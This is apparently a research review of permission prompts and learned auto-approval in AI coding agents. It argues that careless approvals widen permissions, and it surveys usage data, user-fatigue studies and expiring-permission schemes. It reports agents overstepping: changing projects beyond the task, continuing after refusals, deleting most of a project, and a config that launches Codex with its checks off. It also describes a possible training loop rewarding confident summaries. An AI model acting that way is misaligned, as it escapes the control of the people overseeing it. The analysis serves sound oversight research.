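*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, directly compared people's confidence with their results. Its 36 participants completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

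Participants were often confident when the defect remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases (79%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks couldn't have revealed the defect. For instance, rerunning the supplied example would not expose a mistake with refunds if the example contained no refunds.

People had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't, so asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how sure they are.

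People seemed to review more carefully after the agent made a visible mistake, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Another limitation is that Dissanayake and colleagues studied finished code rather than permission prompts, which give people less to inspect but also less time.

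### How much a yes says about what the user wants

These experiments allow a rough estimate of what software can learn from an approval. A yes is informative only if the user is more likely to give it to a request she wants than to one she doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a yes = odds before × P(yes if wanted) ÷ P(yes if unwanted).

With the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 91.7% of harmless requests and 55.0% of harmful ones. An approval multiplied the odds that a request was harmless by about 1.7. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every harmless one, an approval would have multiplied the odds by only 1.16, and by about 1.05 after 50 or more prompts.

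Suppose the software initially estimates a 90% chance that the developer wants a certain action. If she reviews requests like one of Anthropic's testers, her approval should raise the estimate to about 91%.

If she didn't read the prompt the first time, she probably won't read it the next nine times either, so ten approvals may not be much stronger evidence than one. They would be much stronger if she made each decision afresh.

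A refusal is far more informative than an approval. In the group with the conventional prompt, people refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones, so a refusal multiplied the odds that a request was harmful by about 5.4. Starting from the same 90%, one refusal should reduce the software's confidence to about 63%. A learned approver that followed this evidence would give a refusal several times the weight of an approval, but Hedwig's standard update gives the approval more weight when the system asks because of a low score.

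## Why learned permissions widen more easily than they narrow

A permission system can turn a careless approval into a lasting permission. When the agent asks to do something, the developer usually approves, whether or not she has read the request. The software saves her answer as a rule or raises a score, and similar actions then run without a prompt. Because she is no longer asked about those actions, the software gets no refusals that might narrow the permission. When the agent tries something slightly different, she gets a new prompt and probably approves that too, which widens her standing permissions again.

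Narrowing a permission takes more effort than widening it. A user can widen a permission with one answer to a prompt that is already blocking their work. To narrow it, they have to realise that it is too broad, find it and change it. Refusing a later request may not help, because a refusal normally stops only one attempt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a practitioner describes refusing several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

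### How much five approvals prove

An approval multiplies the odds that an action is safe by the likelihood ratio, P(approve | safe) ÷ P(approve | harmful).

Nobody has published how often users approve safe requests, so this calculation uses the 97% overall approval rate in Claude Code instead. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Dividing the approval rate for safe requests by the rate for dangerous ones gives 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.12. For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and approves the other 10%, the ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.10, or 9.7.

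Medicine uses the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests. According to the rough guidelines in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal change in the likelihood of disease, one between 5 and 10 means a moderate change, and one above 10 means a large and often conclusive change.

If the answers are independent, the software can multiply the ratios for repeated approvals together.

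| Reviewer | One approval | Five approvals, each an independent judgement | Five approvals, each repeating the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 13.6% of harmful actions | 1.12 | 1.8 | 1.12 |
| Catches 90% of harmful actions | 9.7 | About 86,000 | 9.7 |

Suppose the software starts with a 90% probability that a certain kind of action is safe. Five independent approvals from the first reviewer raise that to 94%, leaving about a one in 17 chance of harm. Five from the second reviewer leave less than a one in 700,000 chance. Software that only counts approvals would treat the two histories the same way.

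The multiplication assumes that each answer is a new judgment of the action, with a separate chance of error. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak diagnostic test eventually gives accurate results if the errors are independent given the patient's true condition. In practice, the same cause often produces the same error again. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a bowel cancer test that detected 90% of cases. Two rounds would detect 99% if the errors were independent, but correlated results are more plausible, according to the review.

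Answers to permission prompts are probably correlated too, even among careful reviewers, because rereading a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't reveal what it does. If half of a careful reviewer's misses are of this kind, 5% of harmful actions look harmless to her every time. Five approvals then multiply the odds of safety by about 17, which is still useful evidence but about 5,000 times weaker than if her answers were independent.

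### Almost everyone passes a 90% approval threshold

A user who approves 97% of requests, the Claude Code average, would probably right away pass Hedwig's 90% threshold for fewer check-ins. If her decisions are independent, she has about a 98% chance of approving at least 18 of her first 20 requests. Someone who approves everything and a perfect reviewer would also pass, so the threshold can't be used to tell which of these users want less oversight.

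This inference applies an average from Claude Code to Hedwig, a different product that may ask fewer routine questions. If it does, its users would probably refuse a larger share of its requests.

A user who passes the threshold can skip approval for low-risk plans, yet Claude Code users reject plans more often than anything else (39%, against 3% of ordinary permission requests). Suppose ten of the developer's 100 check-ins concern plans and she refuses at those rates. Her overall approval rate is 93.4%, so she passes. If Hedwig counts both kinds of answer and then stops showing her plans, her rate rises to 97% although her judgement hasn't changed. She would seem more willing to skip check-ins because the software had removed the requests she was most likely to refuse. The real effect would be smaller, since only low-risk plans disappear.

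### What the software can't learn once it stops asking

The software learns the developer's answer only if it asks. Machine-learning researchers call this a selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone observes the correct answer (the "label"). *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges don't release defendants at random, so a prediction that works well for the released defendants may work badly for those kept in jail.

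Doctors have long known of a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients have the definitive examination.

Suppose Hedwig handles 1,000 actions, lets 900 run silently and asks about 100. If the developer would have refused 45 of the silent ones, those 45 objections are missing from the approval record, so an accuracy score based on the 100 recorded answers could still look excellent. Even the recorded answers are unreliable labels, because the developer may have said yes carelessly. Bail decisions don't have this second problem, since whether a defendant returned to court is a fact.

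Statistical corrections exist, but they need some cases of each kind to have labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on differences between judges, since lenient judges observe outcomes that stricter ones don't. An approver that has learned from only one developer has no such differences to use. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that common corrections assume every case has some chance of receiving a label, which is rarely reasonable when experts always decide certain cases the same way. An allow rule violates this assumption because a matching action never triggers a prompt, so reweighting the developer's other answers can't recover what she would have said.

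### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied how to learn when only one of two choices produces feedback. The title refers to a person who must taste or discard each apple, and who learns whether it is good only by tasting it. Similarly, permission software gets feedback when it asks the user, but not when it lets an action run silently.

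If the software asks about an action that the user accepts, her approval shows that it didn't need to ask, but if it silently runs an action that she would have refused, it gets no correction.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposite cases that translate well to permissions. Suppose the developer accepts every action except one, such as publishing her project. Software that assumes she accepts everything never asks, so it can publish the project again and again without learning that she objects. Now suppose she refuses every action except one, and the software assumes she refuses everything. It asks each time, so it learns of the exception from her first yes, after only one needless question.

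Helmbold and colleagues found a way to limit the damage, which is to ask occasionally even when the software expects a yes. Raman and colleagues give their bound on the average number of mistakes as

M₊ + 2√(TM₋),

where T is the number of actions. M₊ and M₋ are the most needless questions and missed objections that a learner would make if it always found out the right answer. In the publishing example, such a learner makes no needless questions and misses one objection, so M₊ = 0 and M₋ = 1. Over 10,000 actions, the bound is 2√10,000, or 200 mistakes. Software that never asks could make 10,000 if the agent tried to publish every time. The bound counts a needless question and an unwanted publication as equally bad, which suits the mathematics better than it suits the developer.

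The software can't avoid asking the extra questions, although the later paper *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that it needn't choose them at random. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) reaches a related conclusion about lending. A lender can learn the best policy from its own data if its current policy leaves some chance of either decision, but not if it applies a fixed cut-off.

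### A learner that stays wrong

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves a result closer to Hedwig, because it covers logistic regression. The result concerns a "greedy" learner, which updates its model after each label it receives and makes no allowance for the labels it never sees. In its example, one case in ten belongs to a type that has nothing in common with the others, and that type's true value is only just on the right side of the cut-off. Noise in the early data may put the learner's estimate on the wrong side. The learner then stops collecting labels for that type, so it may never correct the error, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

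A bank that learns only from the loans it grants becomes too strict. It soon finds out which of those loans were mistakes because they go bad, but if it wrongly rejects a group of applicants, it never sees them repay. Permission software becomes too lenient instead, because it stops learning about an action once it approves it automatically. If it asks too often, the user's approvals teach it to ask less, but if it allows something it shouldn't, it gets no feedback to correct the mistake.

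The proof doesn't apply directly to Hedwig, whose 13 features describe all kinds of actions. Refusing one action can therefore lower the score of another that shares some of its features. Results in practice can also be better than the theory suggests. Email spam filters have the same one-sided feedback, and Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study of them in which a simple greedy strategy worked better than the random checks that Helmbold and colleagues proposed.

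The proposed remedy is to take uncertainty into account. The learner collects a label whenever a case could plausibly fall on the other side of the cut-off from its best estimate. A learned approver designed this way would keep asking about unusual actions and stop asking sooner about common ones.

### A needless prompt annoys at once, but a needless permission may never hurt

The developer notices immediately when a prompt interrupts her needlessly, but a permission she didn't need to grant has no effect on her unless the agent uses it to do damage.

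Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad rule saves a user 30 prompts a day at two seconds each, or four hours over a year of 240 working days. If the rule also lets through one harmful action every two years on average, and each takes her 40 hours to repair, she can expect to lose 20 hours a year, five times what she saves.

Her experience would probably suggest otherwise. If the harmful actions arrive at random, she has a 61% chance of seeing none in the first year (e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61). Most users with this rule would have saved four hours by then and have no reason to regret it. Many would reasonably conclude that the rule was safe, and they might add another.

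Companies that make agents get similarly lopsided feedback. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A needless prompt can worsen both measures the same day. An overly broad permission improves them until something goes wrong, and even then the user may blame the agent and overlook the rule that allowed the mistake.

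Interruptions slow work down, so a company that reduces them isn't necessarily being careless. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. More productive developers may be more likely to turn it on, so the actual benefit may be smaller.

### When the work changes and the permission stays

A permission can also come to allow more even if its text stays the same. Suppose the developer saved `npm test *` when her tests checked only calculations. Later, a colleague adds tests that reset a shared database. The rule now allows the agent to reset the database, although neither developer decided that it should.

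The agent can also change after the developer grants a permission. A rule that allows any Python command covers whatever code the agent can write, so a more capable agent can do more under the same rule. It may also make fewer mistakes, which could make the permission safer than when it was granted. But the stored rule contains only a pattern, so neither change prompts the software to review the permission.

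Tasks change most often. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes did more than asked, such as creating extra files and editing the project's introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so no permission check would have stopped them.

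Meanwhile, the user may be paying less attention. In the accompanying survey, 31.8% of respondents said they monitor an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who leave more work to an automated system can lose the skills and knowledge of the situation they would need to step in. They trace this argument to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation.

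### Which links researchers have observed

Product records and experiments support the first part of the loop, in which people approve most requests, safe or not. The evidence is weaker that a user's attention fades over a long session.

Products are designed to turn approvals into standing permissions, and many users create them. About half of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This growth means that more users have rules, not necessarily that each user's rules are getting broader. Anthropic doesn't report how many rules users deleted. The share would also tend to rise anyway, because people who have used a product longer have had more chances to create a rule.

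The missing decisions follow from what a standing permission is, and whole-tool approvals had exactly this effect when Li and colleagues replayed real sessions.

For AI agents, the claim that mistaken permissions persist for lack of feedback is an inference from proofs about simplified learners and evidence from fields such as bail and medicine. The claim about unequal burdens is also inferred, though it is consistent with what users say about interruptions.

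None of these studies followed the same people's permissions for months and compared how much they added with how much they removed. The complete loop is therefore still a hypothesis, though there is good evidence for some of its parts.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a second loop, in the agent's own training. If a company treats tired users' approvals as evidence of success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that people approve quickly. Later approvals would be even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and support it with argument, not measurements.

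### What would stop the loop

If the developer reviews attentively, catching 90% of harmful actions and making fairly independent mistakes, her approvals mostly widen permission for safe actions, as they should. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again.

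The loop would also weaken if software gave refusals enough weight. At the stand-in rates used for the likelihood ratio, it takes about 13 approvals to cancel one refusal. Suppose users approve about 86 of 100 prompts about harmful actions and refuse the other 14. Software that weighs every answer equally would become more permissive, but if it gave each refusal 13 times the weight of an approval, the refusals would easily outweigh the approvals. A careless reviewer's rare refusals should count for more than a careful reviewer's. For the reviewer who catches 90%, one refusal should cancel only about one and a half approvals.

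This works only while the software keeps asking. Once it stops, it can still get other evidence if the harm is visible. Hedwig runs the project's tests after each change it approves, and failed checks affect later scores, so an edit made without asking that breaks the tests can lead to more questions. But sending a password to an outside server may not break any test. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help it distinguish a considered yes from a reflexive one, but Shukla and colleagues don't report whether it does.

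Fewer prompts might improve the user's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second system's reviewer is tired and ready to approve a malicious action. The paper demonstrates that safety can be highest when a system sends only some of the actions it could send for review. If so, saving a rule for `npm test` could make the developer safer by leaving her more attention for the next request. This benefit depends on removing routine prompts while keeping those for dangerous actions. A broad rule for Python would save her as much effort, but it would remove both.

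The approval rate also partly limits this widening. If the developer approves 97 of 100 requests and saved rules later handle 70 of the requests she approved, she approves 27 of the remaining 30, or 90%. If the rules handle one more, her rate falls below Hedwig's threshold. This limit works only if the software calculates the rate from recent answers and doesn't count silent actions as approvals.

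*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes relaxing approval requirements when agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It recommends basing this on data about the agent's performance. Such data could break the loop because it doesn't depend on whether the user read the requests she approved.

Finally, easy revocation would let users correct a permission that had become too broad. Michael and Roesner identify users' ongoing control over permissions they have already granted as one of four main concerns in the research and products they surveyed. But users can't object to an action they don't know about. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and one interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

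## How much unprompted action users now allow, and whether trust explains it

Nobody has traced the full loop from careless approvals to wider permissions, but companies measure how much their agents do without asking. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Experienced users let the agent run without approval prompts about twice as often as new users. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but fatigue, default settings and differences between light and heavy users could produce the same pattern.

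### Auto-approval, interruptions and long turns

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, with no manual approvals. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic measured this by turn instead of by session. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Both rates are low, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, but a turn that goes well needs no interruption. A low interruption rate, like a high approval rate, therefore proves little about how closely users are paying attention.

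The longest turns also got longer. In late September 2025, 99.9% of turns ended within 25 minutes. By early January, that figure had risen to over 45 minutes, though it has fallen somewhat since. Anthropic suggests that many new users and the end of holiday hobby projects may explain the fall. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the near-doubling reflects a few unusually long turns.

### Allow rules and disabled prompts

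About half of active command-line users had a manually created allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. At that pace, every active user would have one within a year, so the growth can't continue for long.

Anthropic also reported in August that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" for `npm test` saves one narrow rule, while bypassing the checks turns off nearly every prompt. The 62% includes anyone who has done either even once, so it is weak evidence of users' current habits.

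A clearer figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that began with permission checks off. Comparing it with the 20% and 40% from February wouldn't reliably show a trend, because the February figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and they count sessions without manual approval, however those sessions began. Anthropic had also introduced auto mode in the meantime, which gave users another way to avoid prompts.

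Later figures will be even harder to interpret because auto mode is now the default, so even a user who has never opened the settings allows a great deal of unprompted action.

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with its checks off. By April 2026, most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app went through Auto-review, measured by the amount of text the model processed. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have stopped the agent 720 times to ask the user, while Auto-review stopped it three times.

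Evidence from outside the two companies is thinner. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the security company UpGuard examined over 18,000 AI agent settings files that developers had made public on GitHub. Roughly a fifth of the developers let their agents take high-risk actions without asking. But developers don't normally publish their local settings files, and those who do may be less careful than most.

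### The case that agents have earned it

Anthropic thinks that as people learn the agent is reliable, they stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. They can still oversee the agent well this way if they can step in when it matters. Anthropic therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

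Some of Anthropic's internal data fits this account. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is sensible to supervise an agent less if it needs less correction. However, a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know the product far better than most users.

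Skilled users also seem to delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

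The raw difference of 140% between novices and experts overstates the effect of expertise itself. After Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert therefore add about 41% (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). The analysis doesn't show whether users approved those actions one at a time.

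In the survey of 107 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 82.2% said they were more likely to do so in a controlled or isolated environment. Most (69.2%) said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. At least ten respondents must have given both answers, presumably because they watch some tasks and not others.

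### What users interrupt for

The rise in interruptions is Anthropic's main evidence that experienced users are still paying attention. Auto-approval itself may cause part of that rise, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt it.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could explain. Suppose users interrupt at a fixed rate in each kind of session, and only the share of auto-approved sessions changes, from 20% to 40%. If both kinds have equally many turns, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9% only if users interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones:

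0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large, so something else has probably changed too. Experienced users may watch more closely, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may attempt harder tasks that need more input.

Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. When a Claude model sorted 500,000 of them by reason, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users had all the help they needed (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% also intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

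Interrupting an agent works well against a wrong approach, which may take several minutes to carry out, but poorly against a command that deletes a folder in under a second. Someone also has to be watching, which gets harder as people delegate more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time rose nearly tenfold.

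### The case for fatigue and defaults

Both companies have blamed the permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that repeated approvals lead people to stop paying close attention, and that one way users avoid the prompts is to skip all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex users switch to full access because the restrictions frustrate them. Both companies were introducing an automated reviewer to fix this, so they had a reason to stress fatigue. Anthropic had no such product to promote in its February study, which described the move to auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust".

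Anthropic infers trust partly from how gradual the change is, but fatigue also builds up gradually. An average over many users can also rise smoothly even if each user turned off the prompts in a moment of irritation, provided those moments came at different times.

If users matched their trust to the risk, the autonomy they grant would depend heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes any variation between developers in which activities they trust agents with, so some may well be judging risk in their own way.

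Another result from the same survey is harder to reconcile with well-judged trust. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. They may have compensated by watching the agent's output, as 57% of all respondents said they do, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

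The default setting could explain part of the change, even if neither trust nor fatigue grew. Claude Code started everyone in a mode that required approval, so a user who wanted auto-approval from the first day had to find the setting. Her switch to auto-approval would look like growing trust even though her preferences had never changed.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic's comparison between new and experienced users has another problem. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends, and probably differed from the typical new user from the start.

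Suppose that 10% of new users are enthusiasts who always auto-approve 45% of their sessions, while the other 90% always auto-approve 17%. The average among new users is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 20%. If only the enthusiasts continue to 750 sessions, the average at that point is 45%. The resulting curve looks much like Anthropic's, even though no user has changed their behaviour.

Auto-approval might also cause people to run more sessions. Someone who doesn't have to answer prompts can start a second session while the first is still running, and so gains "experience" faster.

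Tracking only the users who reached 750 sessions, starting from their first, would show how much of the rise comes from users changing their behavior. If they were already auto-approving 40% of sessions in their first week, neither trust nor fatigue would be needed to explain the difference.

### How to tell trust from fatigue

If individual users do change, trust and fatigue predict different responses to events that companies could observe or arrange.

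| What happens | If trust drives auto-approval | If fatigue drives it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent damages a user's files | The user returns to approving actions, at least for a while | The user soon turns the prompts off again |
| A more reliable model arrives, with the same prompts | Auto-approval rises | Auto-approval hardly changes |
| The software stops asking needless questions | Auto-approval hardly changes | Auto-approval falls |
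| A user works on both a risky and a safe project | Auto-approval is mostly in the safe one | Auto-approval is mostly where prompts are most frequent |

Existing data bears only indirectly on the second row. The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump when a better model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability alone didn't cause the increase. It is also slight evidence against the idea that users respond quickly to improvements in reliability, though their trust may increase after a delay.

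A company could easily test the effect of defaults by randomly starting some new users in Manual mode and others in auto mode, then comparing their settings after 100 sessions. If most people were still in the mode they started with, their settings would be weak evidence of how much they trusted the agent.

Trust and fatigue probably both matter, often for the same person, and deadlines probably matter too. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* trusted the tool but also said that, with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." The product records would show only that the session had no manual approval.

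### Reports of damaged files

Some users have lost data after turning off approval prompts, whatever their reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 public reports it examined, including the 80 where the user had turned on automatic approval. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

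Of the reports of actual harm and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable.

We can't tell from these reports how often auto-approval leads to damage. Only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to be harmful. Most of the reports came from GitHub issues, and someone who lost a whole drive is more likely to post one than someone who restored a file in two minutes. Someone whose password leaked may never find out, and so would not report it.

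The total number of auto-approved sessions is also unknown. Eighty reports would be one for every 12,500 sessions if users had run a million, but one for every 1.25 million if they had run 100 million.

Comparing proportions doesn't solve this, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while the available baseline covers one product in mid-2026, when 25% of Claude Code sessions began with checks off. The result also depends on which reports are counted. Auto-approval featured in 80 of all the reports, or 28%, which is close to the baseline and might suggest that it adds no risk. But if all 80 were among the 158 reports with confirmed harm, the share would be 51%, and auto-approval would look dangerous.

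To estimate the rate of damage, a company would have to randomly sample sessions in each permission mode and count the incidents. Anthropic's comparison of harm in flagged sessions comes closest to this, but those sessions weren't a random sample, and Anthropic published no figure for sessions where the checks were off.

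## Permissions that expire or can be withdrawn

An allow rule for a shell command in Claude Code lasts until someone removes it, even if the user has forgotten it. If permissions expired by default, a rule would lapse unless the user renewed it. The software would then prompt the user again before taking actions it had been running silently, which would give the user a new chance to refuse.

Permissions can expire after a fixed time, after a number of uses, at the end of a session, after a period of disuse, or when the agent or its situation changes. Which of these works depends on why the permission has gone stale. Suppose the developer has 40 allow rules, two of them stale. One lets the agent upload files for a project that ended in spring, and nothing has used it since. The other allows `npm test *`, which the agent runs thirty times a day. That command now resets a shared database because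 of new tests a colleague added.

| The rule expires | Unused upload rule | `npm test *` with the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | Lapses within 30 days | Lapses within 30 days |
| After 100 uses | Stays | Lapses within four days |
| When the session ends | Lapses the same day | Lapses the same day |
| After 60 days without use | Lapses after 60 days | Stays |
| When the tool's version changes | Stays until an update | Stays until an update |

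### Limits on time and on number of uses

A time limit ends both stale rules, but only when the deadline arrives, and it also ends the 38 rules the developer still wants.

A familiar example is sudo, a Linux command that lets authorised users run other commands with administrator rights. According to its manual page, *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, a user who has entered her password can use sudo without it for five minutes by default, timed separately in each terminal. Debian's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)* gives 15 minutes. When the time runs out, the user types her password again and keeps the same rights, so sudo rechecks her identity but not whether she should still be an administrator. Expiring an allow rule is harder, because the software needs to find out whether the user still wants the rule.

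Agents also act much faster than people. An agent stuck in a loop that ran one permitted command a second would run it 604,800 times before a seven-day limit took effect, whereas a limit of 100 uses would stop it in under two minutes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a similar proposal that caps unauthorised operations by number of executions, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's speed.

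The weakness of a use limit is that rules for routine actions expire soonest. At thirty uses a day, the developer would have to renew the rule for `npm test *` twice a week, while a rule for publishing the project, used once a month, would last more than eight years.

### One-time permissions and the end of a session

Chrome has offered "Allow this time" for location, camera and microphone since version 116. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* explains that users often aren't ready to make a lasting decision because they are still finding out whether a site gives them anything in return. The permission ends when the user closes or leaves the page, after five minutes in the background, or after 16 hours at most. The five-minute countdown doesn't start while a site is using the camera or microphone, but the 16-hour limit still applies. Desktop Firefox 115 granted one-time access by default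 for the same three permissions, and Android 11 added an "Only this time" option for them.

This suits a permission that made sense only for the task at hand, such as deleting files during a clean-up. It doesn't prevent harm within the session, and it works only if sessions end. A browser tab usually closes within hours, but an agent may work for days or keep its session in a history that the user can reopen. An agent product could address long-running sessions by copying Chrome's 16-hour cap.

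Session limits are also burdensome for permissions that people use every day. If the developer starts two sessions a day and each needs ten of her rules, she answers 20 questions a day.

### Permissions nobody uses

Phones and browsers also remove permissions that people seem to have abandoned. Android 11 resets an app's sensitive permissions if the user hasn't used it for "a few months", according to Google. In December 2021, Google began extending this to billions more devices (Google, 2021). 9to5Google puts the threshold at three months or more. Google confirmed to The Register (2021) that it had left the period vague on purpose so that nobody could game the system.

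Chrome applies the same idea to websites, as Google's *New performance and safety features are coming to Chrome* announced in 2023. A comment in the source code of Chromium's *unused site permissions manager* (2025) gives the current threshold as 60 days without a visit. Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry* describes a similar feature in Firefox, with a default threshold of 13 months, that is switched on only in Nightly, the browser's test edition. Mozilla chose to target inactive sites instead of capping the life of every permission, so that sites people use often keep their permissions.

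The developer's upload rule would expire this way, and she would see no approval prompt unless she needed the rule again later. But `npm test *` would stay, because the agent uses it every day.

For agents, it also matters whose use of a permission keeps it from expiring. An agent can use an allow rule all night while its user sleeps, and if those uses restart the expiry period, the agent renews its own permission. Firefox records the last time the person clicked or typed on a site, regardless of what the site does. The closest equivalent for agents would be the last time the user saw or approved an action under the rule. Measuring attention also has a drawback, since some software does its job without anyone opening it. The Register gives the example of a child safety app that would stop working if it lost access to location data.

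If a user clicks "Allow again" after Chrome has removed a site's permissions, Chrome won't remove them automatically again. This avoids bothering people about a site they visit twice a year, but it weakens the protection because the site stays exempt even if the user never visits it again.

The best-measured of these schemes is Chrome's removal of notification permissions. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that people interact with fewer than 1% of the notifications they receive. Google therefore tested removing the permission from sites that sent many notifications and got very little engagement. Notification overload fell significantly, total clicks hardly changed, and sites that sent fewer notifications gained clicks.

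Agarwal gives no figures for these effects. Notifications are also easy to measure, because the browser can count how often people ignore them. A stale allow rule may have no visible effect for a year and then let an agent delete a folder, so a trial would need far more users or time to show that expiry had prevented damage.

According to Google, Chrome also withdraws notification permission from sites that have repeatedly received warnings about suspicious notifications. An agent product could similarly suspend an auto-approval rule after the agent uses it to overreach.

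### When the agent, the tool or the task changes

A narrow approval rule usually doesn't cover a new folder or recipient, but it still applies after the agent or a tool changes to a new version.

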